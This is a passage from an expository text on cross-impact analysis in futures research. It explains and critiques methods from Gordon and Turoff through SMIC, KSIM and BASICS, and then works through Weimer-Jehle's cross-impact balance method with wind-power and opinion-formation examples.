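Their objections seem right. Letting people revise their answers until the output looks right also makes the model much less likely to surprise them, because someone who is sure the train will come can keep adjusting the matrix until it gives that result.

Enzer, who had used the law of total probability to check his respondents' answers in 1971, later accepted part of Turoff's view. He and a colleague, Alter, argued that the early studies had caused the confusion by describing future events without any real sense of sequence and by collecting judgements in a way that blurred the difference between correlation and causation. They concluded that conditional probabilities do not apply directly to causal situations.

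### What respondents seem to do

This matters because experts asked for ordinary conditional probabilities may not give them. Mitchell and Tydeman reported in 1978, from studies still in progress, that participants were "frequently confused and unsure of the interpretation" of the questions. Many took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first". Schindler quotes these findings, which come without figures. They show that the causal reading was common enough to worry two experienced researchers, but not that most people, or most experts, read the questions that way.

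Incoherent answers are common. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* starts from the observation that decision makers' initial probabilities generally need revision before the whole system is coherent. This is weak evidence for the causal reading, because people who understood the question as an ordinary conditional probability but were bad at arithmetic would also give incoherent answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask some people about "A first" and others about "A at any time", and compare the answers.

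Mitchell and Tydeman used group averages partly because averaging made incoherent pairs rarer, but even two coherent experts can have an incoherent average. Suppose one expert gives m and n a probability of 0.80 each, and 0.90 if the other occurs. A second expert gives m a probability of 0.20 and n a probability of 0.40, with 0.60 for n if m occurs and 0.30 for m if n occurs. Both experts obey the symmetry rule. Their averaged answers give a 37.5 percent probability that m and n both occur if one starts from m, and 36 percent if one starts from n. The gap is small here, but averaging alone produces it.

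### Eight outcomes for two events

Mitchell and Tydeman's solution was to separate outcomes by which event is settled first. Two events have four outcomes if order is ignored: both occur, neither occurs, or either one occurs alone. Splitting each by order makes eight. The table shows these eight for computing and poor returns. The number of futures in each row is invented, but the totals match Gordon's initial probabilities, and the first four rows match his conditional probabilities when "if it occurs" is read as "if it occurs first".

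| Settled first | Settled second | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing arrives | Poor returns occur | 5 |
| Computing arrives | Poor returns do not occur | 95 |
| Poor returns occur | Computing arrives | 60 |
| Poor returns occur | Computing does not arrive | 60 |
| Computing does not arrive | Poor returns occur | 75 |
| Computing does not arrive | Poor returns do not occur | 300 |
| Poor returns do not occur | Computing arrives | 90 |
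| Poor returns do not occur | Computing does not arrive | 315 |

When computing comes first, poor returns follow in 5 futures out of 100, and when poor returns come first, computing follows in 60 out of 120, or 0.50. Both figures match Gordon's matrix, so the contradiction disappears.

The table also gives the ordinary conditional probabilities. Computing arrives in 250 futures, and 65 of these also have poor returns, so the probability of poor returns given computing is 0.26. This is higher than the overall probability of 0.20, even though computing almost eliminates poor returns when it comes first. In most of the futures with both, the poor returns came first and led the companies to turn to computers. An analyst who entered Gordon's 0.05 as an ordinary conditional probability would get both the size and the direction of the connection wrong.

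To fill in such a table for a real pair, Mitchell and Tydeman needed the two initial probabilities and five more answers. Four are the chances of one event after the other has occurred or failed to occur. The fifth is the chance that a particular event came first if both occurred, which is 5 in 65 here. These seven answers, and the requirement that all the futures add up to the total, give eight equations for the eight unknowns. A negative number in any row means that the answers are incoherent, so the causal reading still needs coherence checks, though they test different conditions.

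The price is a longer questionnaire. Ten events have 45 pairs, so five questions per pair make 225, where an ordinary matrix has 90. Mitchell and Tydeman realised that people might struggle with the two questions about an event failing to occur, and offered a shortcut that leaves them out and reduces the total to 135. It estimates the chance of both events from the other answers, with an error that they put at 10 to 20 percent for highly correlated events. The error can be larger. For the computing example the shortcut gives

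0.25 × 0.05 × 5/65 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 60/65 = 0.093

whereas the table has both events in only 6.5 percent of futures.

The questions about non-occurrence are also awkward because, strictly speaking, an event has not failed to happen until its stated date arrives, and by then it is too late for the failure to influence anything. "Poor returns fail to occur first" makes sense only if something rules them out early. That can happen, as when a parliament rejects a bill for good, but many events on a typical list remain possible until their date passes.

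### Learning that something has happened, and making it happen

The reading an analyst needs depends on how the matrix will be used. Suppose there is an even chance that tunnelling becomes cheap, which would raise the probability of a fast underground train from 0.10 to 0.30 and that of a deep store for nuclear waste from 0.20 to 0.80. Suppose also that neither the train nor the store affects the other.

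Overall, then, the train has a 20 percent chance and the store a 50 percent chance. News that the store has opened would be good news for anyone hoping for the train, because it would raise the probability that tunnelling had become cheap from 50 to 80 percent. The train's chance would go up to

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.26

That is the correct ordinary conditional probability, and anyone estimating how often the train and the store will exist together should use it. But if a government paid for a waste store regardless of the cost of tunnels, the train would still have a 20 percent chance. If the matrix contained the 0.26, a policy test would wrongly show that building the store makes the train more likely.

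The policy tests that Gordon and Hayward introduced therefore need causal answers, and coherence checks designed for ordinary conditional probabilities can distort those answers. In the computing example, an analyst who trusted the 0.50 would have to change the 0.05 to 0.40 to satisfy the symmetry rule, which would imply that computers double the chance of poor returns. An analyst who trusted the 0.05 would have to change the 0.50 to about 0.06, which would imply that poor returns discourage companies from using computers. Either change would replace a reasonable judgement about causes with one that nobody had made.

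Helmer (1977) adopted the causal interpretation in *Problems in futures research*, eleven years after he and Gordon invented the method. He proposed a new causal model intended to avoid others' criticisms of "correlational" cross-impact analysis. However, an analyst can't use a causal matrix to calculate the chance that several events will all occur without also knowing how often each comes first. When a pair of entries breaks the symmetry rule, asking the expert which event would come first is safer than letting a program correct the numbers.

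## How did the methods of the 1970s and 1980s turn judgements into scenarios?

Forecasters needed a rule for turning a matrix of judgements into a description of the future, and between about 1970 and 1985 they tried very different ones. Some programs revised the probabilities of individual events. Others produced a single scenario, a probability for every possible scenario, or curves showing how a set of variables would rise and fall.

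### Multiplying the odds

Enzer made the smallest change, replacing the quadratic with multiplied odds and keeping the rest of the simulation. Gordon illustrates this technique with his matrix of four unnamed events. Each cell below gives an event's new probability and, in brackets, the *odds ratio*, the factor by which its odds change.

| If this event occurs | Its initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes | Event 4 becomes |
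|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 (× 1.50) | 0.85 (× 1.89) | 0.40 (× 0.67) |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 (× 4.50) | – | 0.60 (× 0.50) | 0.55 (× 1.22) |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 (× 0.53) | 0.50 (× 1.50) | – | 0.60 (× 1.50) |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 (× 1.00) | 0.70 (× 3.50) | 0.55 (× 0.41) | – |

Event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60. The odds, p/(1 − p), go up from 0.25/0.75, or one third, to 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by one third gives the odds ratio of 4.5. (Gordon prints 1.90 and 0.55 for two of the other ratios, apparently because he divided odds that he had already rounded.)

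Unlike the 1968 program, Gordon's program also changes the odds of other events when an event fails to occur. Event 1 has a 1.7 percent chance if event 2 does not occur, so its odds are divided by about 20 when event 2 fails.

In one possible run, the program picks event 2 and draws the random number 0.31, which is below 0.40, so event 2 occurs. Events 1 and 3 now each have a probability of 0.60, and event 4 has a probability of 0.55. The program picks event 3 next and draws 0.22, so event 3 occurs too. That cuts event 1's odds from 1.5 to 0.79, a probability of 0.44, and raises event 4's probability to 0.65. Event 4 does not occur, because its draw is 0.81, and this leaves event 1's probability unchanged. Event 1 then occurs on a draw of 0.40. The scenario for this run contains events 1, 2 and 3, but not event 4.

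Gordon must mean to multiply an event's current odds each time, although his printed instructions have "initial odds". With the initial odds, each new impact would cancel the effect of the previous one, and event 3 would have lowered event 1 to 0.15 as if event 2 had never happened.

If events 3 and 4 both occur, multiplying the odds raises event 2's odds by a factor of 1.5 × 3.5, or 5.25, and its probability to 0.78. This assumes that the two events help in separate ways. If both remove the same obstacle, such as a shortage of money, the second should add very little.

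If the experts have already allowed for the other events, the simulation returns roughly the probabilities they supplied. When the program simulates event 2 first, then event 3, then event 1, event 1 occurs in 25.1 percent of runs, close to the expert's estimate of 25 percent. How often events occur together is less stable, because the matrix breaks the symmetry rule. To be consistent with the 0.60 probability of event 1 given event 2, event 1 would have to raise the probability of event 2 to 0.96 instead of 0.50. The program doesn't resolve this conflict, so events 1 and 2 both occur in 24 percent of runs when it simulates event 2 first, but in 12.5 percent when it simulates event 1 first.

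In 1980 Enzer built a system called Interax on the same idea. According to Panula-Ontto, it came with a ready-made set of technical, social and economic developments, so analysts only had to add the events specific to their problem. This saved a lot of work, but part of every study then rested on judgements that its own experts had not made.

### Turoff's single scenario

Turoff, who had a doctorate in physics, looked for a scale on which impacts could simply be added. Probabilities are awkward to add because they can't go above 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive for anything more likely and negative for anything less likely. In Turoff's model of 1972, the log-odds of event i are a sum of influences:

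ln[Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)] = Gᵢ + the sum of CᵢₖPₖ over all the other events k

Cᵢₖ is the impact of event k on event i. Gᵢ is a constant that makes the equation reproduce the expert's initial probability. In *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, Turoff and Bañuls interpret Gᵢ as the influence of all the events the analyst left off the list.

To find the impact of event j, the analyst asks how probable event i would be if j were certain to occur, and calculates

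Cᵢⱼ = [log-odds of i if j occurs − initial log-odds of i] / (1 − Pⱼ)

The formula divides by 1 − Pⱼ because the probability of event j rises from Pⱼ to 1. C is therefore the change in the log-odds of event i per unit change in the probability of event j.

Suppose event i has a probability of 0.5 and event j one of 0.6, and that i would rise to 0.75 if j occurred. If j occurs, its probability rises by 0.4 and the log-odds of i rise from 0 to ln 3, or about 1.10, so C is 1.10/0.4, or about 2.75. If j does not occur, its probability falls by 0.6 and the log-odds of i fall by 2.75 × 0.6, or 1.65, which gives i a probability of about 0.16.

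The law of total probability gives a different answer, (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.75)/0.40 = 0.125. Turoff's model takes the weighted average of the log-odds instead of the probabilities, so the two methods agree only roughly. Turoff did not consider this a mistake, because he held that the entries did not have to obey the usual laws of probability. Turoff and Bañuls point out that the equation has the same form as the one physicists use for the probability that an atom is in an excited state, and that quantum probabilities don't follow ordinary rules either. This similarity is no reason to think that expert opinion follows quantum rules.

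Reading G as the influence of unlisted events also needs care, because G depends on how the listed events are worded. In the example, G is −1.65. If the analyst rewords event j as its opposite, "j does not happen", its probability becomes 0.4, C becomes −2.75 and G becomes +1.10. The supposed influence of unlisted events has changed from strongly negative to positive, although neither the world nor the expert's opinion has changed.

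Turoff's program produces one scenario. It takes the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1 and treats it as occurring if the probability is above 0.5 and as not occurring if it is below. It then recalculates the probabilities of the remaining events and repeats the process until none are left. It uses no random numbers, so the same matrix always gives the same scenario.

Turoff and Bañuls apply this to software projects, with 18 events and about 196 estimates, all by Turoff. Four of the events are starting conditions, such as whether the organisation prefers to buy ready-made software. That policy's impact on whether a management committee decides the requirements is 4.47. In probabilities, the committee has a 70 percent chance of deciding them, which falls to 20 percent without the policy and rises to about 96 percent with it.

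They first consider an organisation that buys ready-made software, has no separate evaluation unit or technological products, and does not expect its managers to understand computers. Once the program has set these conditions, the chance that users will consider the new system a success falls from 40 to 0.5 percent. The chance of an early cost-benefit study falls from 85 to 66 percent, then rises to 99.7 percent at the next step, when changes in other events affect it. In the final scenario, development and maintenance both run over budget and the users are unhappy.

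The second organisation is the same except that it deals in technology. After the first step, its chance of pleasing the users is 16 percent, more than thirty times the first organisation's, but the other events end up the same in both final scenarios. A planner who saw only the two scenarios would conclude that being a technology company made no difference.

Treating every probability as a yes or a no can also turn a small difference of opinion into a different future. In the earlier example, event i has a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.75 if j occurs. If an expert gives j a probability of 0.51, the program counts j, and then i, as occurring, but at 0.49 it counts neither.

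### A probability for every scenario

Dalkey, the co-inventor of Delphi, wanted the judgements to obey the laws of probability before anyone built scenarios from them. His 1972 model, which Linstone and Turoff later included in *The Delphi Method*, works with conditional probabilities and has a test called the "rule of the triangle". If the judgements are coherent, P(1|2)/P(2|1) must equal P(1)/P(2), and the same holds for any other pair. Multiplying these ratios around three events makes the initial probabilities cancel, which leaves

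P(1|2) × P(2|3) × P(3|1) = P(2|1) × P(3|2) × P(1|3)

In Gordon's matrix, the left side is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the right side is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.045. The two sides should be equal, but the left is almost six times the right. The test is useful because it doesn't use the initial probabilities, so an expert can't make the matrix pass by changing them.

In France, Duperrin and Godet used a computer to search for the coherent set of probabilities closest to the experts' answers. (Gordon's history mistakenly names Gabus in place of Godet.) They called their method SMIC 74, from the French for "cross-impact systems and matrices". Experts give each event's initial probability, its probability if each other event occurs, and its probability if each other event does not occur, so ten events need 190 answers.

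The unknowns are the probabilities of all 2ⁿ scenarios. None can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. For any pair, the probability that i and j both occur is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios that contain both. The computer chooses the scenario probabilities that make this total as small as possible:

- for every ordered pair, the square of the difference between P(j) × P(i|j), taken from the experts, and the summed probability of the scenarios in which i and j both occur;
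- plus the square of the difference between P(not j) × P(i|not j) and the summed probability of the scenarios in which i occurs and j does not.

For events 1 and 2 in Gordon's matrix, SMIC's least-squares method gives about 18 percent, halfway between 24 and 12.5 percent. A random-order simulation gives the same figure, but SMIC changes the judgements openly, so the experts can see how the program changed their answers and object.

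The result is a list of all the scenarios in order of probability. Godet recommended taking a group of the most probable ones and studying them by other means. He also suggested changing each event's probability in turn, by 10 percent for example, and recording how the other probabilities changed. This test identifies events that affect many others, which are good targets for intervention, and events that many others affect, which are risky to make promises about.

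The ranking is less solid than it looks, because answers about pairs don't determine the probabilities of whole scenarios. For three events that each have a probability of 0.5, whatever happens to either of the others, all of the following distributions give a total error of zero:

| Scenario | First solution | Second solution | Third solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three occur | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
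| Exactly two occur (each of three scenarios) | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one occurs (each of three scenarios) | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| None occurs | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |

The scenarios at the top of the first ranking are impossible in the second. The third solution treats the events as fully independent. Many people would prefer it because it is the most even, but that preference isn't based on the experts' answers.

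The problem grows quickly with the number of events. In a study of six events, answers about single events and pairs can fix at most 22 quantities, but there are 64 scenarios. With ten events, they can fix at most 56, but there are 1,024 scenarios. Panula-Ontto notes that Godet himself acknowledged that there were multiple solutions and that the program's choice among them was somewhat arbitrary. Correcting the experts' answers is sensible, but a user of SMIC should want to know how far a scenario's probability could move without worsening the fit.

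### Variables instead of events

Julius Kane's KSIM, also from 1972, has no events at all. Many of the things planners care about, such as car ownership or air pollution, rise and fall without ever happening on a particular date. Kane represented each one as a variable, xᵢ, that ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level the analyst thinks possible. The matrix contains the strength of each variable's impact on the others, positive or negative. At each step of time, Δt, the program raises every variable to a power:

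xᵢ(t + Δt) = xᵢ(t)ᵖ, where p = (1 + Δt × N)/(1 + Δt × M)

M is the total of the impacts that promote xᵢ, each multiplied by the current level of the variable it comes from. N is the same total for the impacts that inhibit xᵢ, without their minus signs. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power p makes it larger when p is less than 1 and smaller when p is greater than 1, so xᵢ rises if the promoting impacts outweigh the inhibiting ones. xᵢ always stays between 0 and 1.

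Suppose passenger numbers on a fast underground train are at 0.20 of their maximum. Tunnelling capacity, at 0.50, promotes them with a strength of 2, and car ownership, at 0.60, inhibits them with a strength of 1. M is then 1.0 and N is 0.6. With a step of 0.1, p is 1.06/1.10 = 0.964, and passenger numbers rise to 0.20^0.964, or 0.212. The program updates tunnelling and car ownership in the same step, then repeats the calculation from the new levels. More train passengers can reduce car ownership, which then inhibits passenger numbers less.

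In KSIM, influence can circulate among the variables for as long as the analyst likes, whereas in the event methods the program never goes back to an event it has decided. Two KSIM variables can also affect each other in opposite directions without breaking the laws of probability, because their levels are not probabilities.

As with the quadratic, the algebra introduces assumptions that nobody has explicitly made. For small time steps, the change in a variable is proportional to −x ln x, which is largest when x is about 0.37. Every variable is therefore most responsive at 37 percent of its maximum, whether it is rail traffic or a birth rate. The growth rate also depends on the chosen maximum. If the analyst doubles the estimate of how many people the train could carry, today's traffic becomes 0.10 instead of 0.20. With the same impacts, the number of passengers then grows 43 percent faster,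 because −ln x rises from 1.61 to 2.30.

Panula-Ontto doubts that KSIM is a cross-impact method, since it can't be used to answer the questions that Gordon and Helmer's method was designed for. He also finds its variables too abstract for the results to support clear recommendations, and notes that the impacts stay fixed for the whole period. An analyst could easily remove the last limitation by changing the matrix partway through. The abstractness is harder to fix, because "0.6 of the maximum public support" has no obvious meaning that two experts would share.

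Gordon mentions that Bonnicksen used EZ-IMPACT, a program based on Kane's algorithm, to run workshop games for groups in dispute over a policy. Other work kept both events and variables. At The Futures Group, a consultancy, John Stover joined a time-dependent cross-impact matrix to a conventional simulation of Uruguay's economy, so that an event could change the equations while the model ran.

### Several outcomes and a simple scale

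A yes-or-no event is often an unnatural way to describe a factor. The price of oil, for example, might fall, stay about the same or rise. An analyst using Gordon's method or SMIC needs a separate event for each outcome, and has to enter impacts that stop any two from occurring together. BASICS, from Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, lets one factor have several states. Honton and colleagues described it in 1984 and called the factors *descriptors*.

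BASICS also made the questions easier for experts to answer. They still give each state an initial probability, but instead of estimating conditional probabilities, they choose a point on a short scale from strongly inhibiting to strongly promoting. The program then converts that point into a change in probability.

Suppose the cost of tunnelling has a 30 percent chance of falling, a 50 percent chance of staying the same and a 20 percent chance of rising, and that a rating of +2 multiplies a state's odds by three while −1 halves them. An expert thinks that generous public funding promotes falling costs at +2 and inhibits rising costs at −1. The program does all the arithmetic. It first changes the three probabilities to 56, 50 and 11 percent. These add up to 117, so it scales them back to 48, 43 and 9 percent, which makes falling costs the most likely outcome.

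The scale saves effort, but it moves a decision from the expert to the designer of the program. An expert who chooses +2 probably doesn't have a factor of three in mind, and another designer could have chosen two or five. With a factor of two, costs would still be more likely to stay the same than to fall. The impacts also can't be checked against the laws of probability until someone decides what +2 means.

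BASICS finds scenarios by taking each state in turn, assuming first that it is true and then that it is false, and working out each time which state every other descriptor takes. Ten descriptors with three states each therefore need 60 runs, although they have 59,049 possible scenarios. The procedure has no random element. If the same scenario keeps turning up from different starting assumptions, the analyst treats it as consistent and fairly probable.

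Panula-Ontto considers this procedure poorly suited to testing policies, because it produces no revised probabilities to compare before and after. That may matter little to a planner who mainly wants a few futures to think about. But the number of runs that lead to a scenario doesn't measure its probability, because an unlikely state gets as many runs as a likely one.

### The same answers, different futures

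A forecast can depend as much on the program as on the experts. When Turoff's procedure is applied to Gordon's four-event matrix, events 1 and 3 are equally close to certain at the start, so the program could begin with either. If it begins with event 3 and decides that it occurs, the probability of event 1 falls to 0.15, and the program rules event 1 out. Event 4 now has a probability of about 0.64, so the program decides that it occurs. This raises the probability of event 2 to 0.75, so event 2 occurs too. In this case, beginning with event 1 gives the same scenario, in which events 2, 3 and 4 occur and event 1 does not.

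Gordon's simulation can process four events in 24 different orders. An exact calculation across all 24 shows that the most common scenario, in about 26 percent of runs, is that only event 3 occurs. Turoff's scenario occurs in only about 13 percent. Both methods use the same expert answers, but the results differ because Turoff's program turns a probability of 0.64 into a certainty and then applies event 4's full effect to event 2, while in many of the simulation's runs event 4 does not occur.

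The arithmetic in both programs is correct, and the matrix doesn't contain enough information to show which program is right. The most common scenario in a simulation also depends on the random order, which no expert chose. Jackson and Lawton proposed their bounds as a possible replacement for the simulation. As SMIC shows, requiring results to obey the laws of probability doesn't determine which program to use.

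Defenders of cross-impact analysis responded by making modest claims for it. *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling*, a working paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, treats cross-impact gaming as "a pre-analytical approach" that might provide intuitions for a full investigation later. Gordon similarly argues that a surprising result makes researchers re-examine their view of the world. In 1994, though, his list of open questions still included whether the method really converges and what to do with incoherent answers.

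This defence works for a group that wants to improve its own thinking, but not for a report that tells a government which scenario is most likely. A better protection is to run the same matrix through more than one program and see which results they share. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* does this with random simulation and Turoff's equation, to find out how revising the probabilities affects the ranking of events by their expected impact. In Gordon's example, event 3 occurs and event 1 doesn't in both leading scenarios, so a planner could rely on those two outcomes more than on either program's results for events 2 and 4.

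Cross-impact balances, or CIB, kept several features of these methods. In the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts list descriptors with several states each, as in BASICS, and judge how strongly each state promotes or inhibits the others. As in KSIM, they treat the factors as one system in which influence can form loops. But CIB has no initial probabilities for impacts to multiply, so there is no need to decide one event before another.

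## How do cross-impact balances work?

A cross-impact balance tests whether the parts of a complete scenario support one another. The analyst assumes one state for every descriptor, adds up the impacts of those states on each descriptor, and rejects the scenario if the impacts on any descriptor favour a state other than the one assumed. For a small system, the analyst can do the arithmetic on paper.

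### An electricity study in Stuttgart

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle devised the method in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. The Center for Technology Assessment in Baden-Württemberg, a research institute in Stuttgart, carried out the study. Georg Förster published the first application in 2002, and Weimer-Jehle published his full description in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2006.

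Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, argues that many problems in planning for the future have too many connected parts to work through by thought and discussion alone, and that experts understand the connections too loosely to build a credible mathematical simulation. An electricity market is one example, because it depends on political decisions and public attitudes as well as on fuel costs.

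Herman Kahn, who created the modern idea of a scenario, thought that formal techniques got in the way of thinking. Weimer-Jehle disagrees, citing the psychologist George Miller, who concluded in 1956 that people can reliably handle about seven interacting elements at once, give or take two. Even if only half of the 90 possible interactions between ten factors matter, a scenario writer has to weigh 45. The comparison is loose, because Miller's evidence came from tasks such as repeating items from a list, and scenario writers can use paper, though paper doesn't help much with tens of thousands of combinations.

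The older cross-impact methods could handle large numbers of combinations. But Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, calls their calculations "more or less heuristic" and repeats a common criticism that expert judgements are a poor basis for complex quantitative calculations. His solution, CIB, asks experts for less and uses simpler arithmetic. It has no initial probabilities, so nobody has to ask whether an expert already allowed for the other events when estimating them. It also has no conditional probabilities, so the experts' answers can't break the laws of probability.

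### Descriptors, states and impacts

As in BASICS, the analyst gives each descriptor several states. The states must exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities the study considers. For example, the Cascade Institute's descriptor for global governance has four states: minimal engagement, bloc consolidation, multilateral cooperation and "thick" global governance.

Experts then judge how each state of one descriptor affects each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A rating of +3 means the first state strongly promotes the second, +1 means it does so weakly, and 0 means it has no direct impact. Negative numbers mean the first state hinders the second. Weimer-Jehle allows higher numbers for exceptionally strong impacts.

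The expert should enter only direct impacts. If public support lowers energy prices only by getting more wind turbines built, the expert should enter the impact of support on building and the impact of building on prices, and put 0 for the impact of support on prices. The calculation already follows this chain, so a separate entry for it would count the same influence twice.

An invented example has three descriptors, each with two states: the energy price (high or low), public support for wind power (strong or weak), and the build-out of wind farms (fast or slow). The expert thinks that strong support helps wind farms get permission and that high prices make them more profitable. A fast build-out lowers the price of energy, and it also strengthens support because more people earn money from wind. The sources of influence are in the rows:

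| | Price high | Price low | Support strong | Support weak | Build-out fast | Build-out slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price high** | – | – | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Price low** | – | – | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Support strong** | 0 | 0 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| **Support weak** | 0 | 0 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Build-out fast** | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| **Build-out slow** | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

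Opposite states have opposite signs throughout, so the expert makes only four judgements. The matrix contains two loops. Support and building reinforce each other, while high prices encourage building, which then lowers prices.

### Testing a scenario

Suppose an analyst wants to test a future with high energy prices, strong public support and a fast build-out of wind farms. The combination sounds plausible, since high prices and public support are both good reasons to build. To test it, the analyst adds up the rows for these three states column by column.

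For the build-out, high prices contribute +1 to "fast" and strong support contributes +2, for a total of +3. The total for "slow" is −3. These totals are *impact scores*, and together they form the *impact balance* of the build-out. This balance passes because the scenario assumes a fast build-out and "fast" has the higher score.

Only the build-out affects the price, and a fast build-out of wind farms gives "high" a score of −1 and "low" a score of +1. The price balance therefore fails, because the scenario assumes a high price. This makes the whole scenario inconsistent, regardless of the balances for the other two descriptors.

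Changing the price to low repairs the scenario. The price now passes, with +1 for "low" against −1 for "high". Support passes with +2 against −2. The build-out loses some of its advantage because low prices discourage investors, but strong support outweighs them and "fast" still wins:

+2 (strong support) − 1 (low price) = +1 for "fast"

−2 (strong support) + 1 (low price) = −1 for "slow"

In symbols, let zᵢ be the state that the scenario assumes for descriptor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the impact of that state on state l of descriptor j. The scenario is consistent if

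Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every descriptor j and every one of its states l. The left side is the impact score of the state that the scenario assumes, and the right side is the score of any alternative. The sign is "greater than or equal to", so a tie passes.

The *consistency margin* of a descriptor is the score of its assumed state minus the highest score among its other states. A scenario's margin is the lowest margin of any of its descriptors. For low prices, strong support and a fast build-out, the three margins are 2, 4 and 2, so the scenario has a margin of 2. All eight scenarios are short enough to list:

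| Price | Support | Build-out | Price margin | Support margin | Build-out margin | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Fast | −2 | +4 | +6 | No |
| High | Strong | Slow | +2 | −4 | −6 | No |
| High | Weak | Fast | −2 | −4 | −2 | No |
| High | Weak | Slow | +2 | +4 | +2 | **Yes** |
| Low | Strong | Fast | +2 | +4 | +2 | **Yes** |
| Low | Strong | Slow | −2 | −4 | −2 | No |
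| Low | Weak | Fast | +2 | −4 | −6 | No |
| Low | Weak | Slow | −2 | +4 | +6 | No |

In one consistent scenario, the public likes wind power, wind farms go up quickly and energy is cheap. The other has the opposite state for every descriptor, with an unenthusiastic public, few new wind farms and expensive energy. Weimer-Jehle proves that consistent scenarios come in such mirror-image pairs whenever reversing the order of both descriptors' states leaves every block of the matrix unchanged, as it does here. Two neatly opposite futures from a matrix like this one are therefore partly a result of how the expert filled it in.

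The rule also differs from picking the scenario with the highest total impact score. Adding up the scores of the three assumed states gives +4 for the consistent scenario with a fast build-out (1 + 2 + 1). The rejected scenario with high prices, strong support and a fast build-out also gets +4 (−1 + 2 + 3). Its fast build-out has the highest score possible, but that doesn't make up for the −1 for high prices.

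Weimer-Jehle draws an analogy with game theory. If each descriptor were a player whose payoff was the impact score of its state, a consistent scenario would be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

### How much do the numbers matter?

Multiplying every number in the matrix by ten would change the margins but not the list of consistent scenarios. Weimer-Jehle proves that the same holds for any positive multiplier, even one applied only to the impacts on a single descriptor. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide how far a rating of +2 should change a probability, as in BASICS. Each rating only has to be in proportion to the other ratings for impacts on the same descriptor.

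Weimer-Jehle describes the scale as ordinal, meaning that it ranks impacts by strength without measuring how far apart they are. Adding the ratings requires more than a ranking, because it treats two weak impacts as exactly equal to one moderate impact. Experts probably don't have such a precise ratio in mind when they choose between +1 and +2.

In the wind example, the order of the ratings is enough to identify the consistent scenarios. The same two scenarios are consistent for any positive ratings, as long as support affects the build-out at least as strongly as the price does. The price never determines the pace of the build-out, because support always outweighs it. Removing the price's impact on the build-out altogether would therefore give the same two scenarios.

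But the result can change quickly once the order is in doubt. Suppose the expert rates the impact of the price on the build-out at 2 instead of 1. In the scenario with cheap energy and strong support, "fast" and "slow" now both score 0. The scenario still passes, but with a margin of 0, and Weimer-Jehle calls such a scenario "marginal". With a rating of 3, "slow" wins, so the scenario fails, and its mirror image fails in the same way. None of the eight scenarios is then consistent, and repeatedly correcting the failing descriptors cycles through the same scenarios.

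A margin of 2 therefore gives less protection than it seems to. When opposite states have opposite signs, changing one judgement by one point raises one score and lowers the other by one point each, which can reduce the margin to zero.

The way an expert writes down a judgement can have the same effect. Suppose someone enters +2 for the impact of strong support on a fast build-out but leaves the impact on a slow one at 0, thinking the +2 makes a second entry unnecessary. The gap between the two entries is then 2 instead of 4, so strong support counts for half as much. With low prices, "fast" and "slow" now tie at +1.

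Weimer-Jehle shows that adding the same number to all the impacts of one state on one descriptor changes nothing, because only the differences between those impacts matter. For example, +2 and −2 mean the same as +4 and 0. He recommends making each such group of numbers add up to zero. The calculation works without this, but a zero sum reflects how promoting one state holds back its alternatives, and it stops experts from using different conventions in different parts of the matrix.

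### Five acquaintances

Weimer-Jehle's example is about five people forming opinions on a public question. Each can agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

Tom thinks highly of Helen, and her agreement promotes his at +3, but his opinion doesn't affect hers. Tom also listens to Max, at a strength of 2. Ray wants to disagree with Max, at a strength of 3, and is inclined to be indifferent when Max is. Ray and Helen influence each other at a strength of 2. Max listens to Nancy more than to Tom. Max slightly influences Nancy, who pays attention to Helen only when Helen agrees with the statement.

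Weimer-Jehle first tests a scenario in which Tom is indifferent, Ray and Helen agree, and Nancy and Max disagree:

| Person | Assumed opinion | Score for agreeing | Score for indifference | Score for disagreeing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Indifferent | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Nancy | Disagrees | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Ray | Agrees | +5 | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Helen | Agrees | +2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
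| Max | Disagrees | −2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Tom and Nancy fail the consistency test. Helen's agreement gives Tom +3 for agreeing, and Max's disagreement takes away only 2, so Tom has no reason to stay indifferent. Helen's influence on Nancy also outweighs Max's, by 2 to 1. Changing Tom's and Nancy's opinions wouldn't make the scenario consistent, because Max listens to them and would no longer have a reason to disagree.

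Only 2 of the 243 scenarios are consistent. In the first, all five people are indifferent. In the second, Nancy and Max agree with the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree.

In the scenario with five indifferent people, everyone except Ray scores 0 for all three opinions, so the matrix gives no reason to prefer indifference to the other two. The scenario passes because ties pass, and its margin is 0. The second scenario has a margin of 1, and every assumed opinion in it scores higher than its alternatives.

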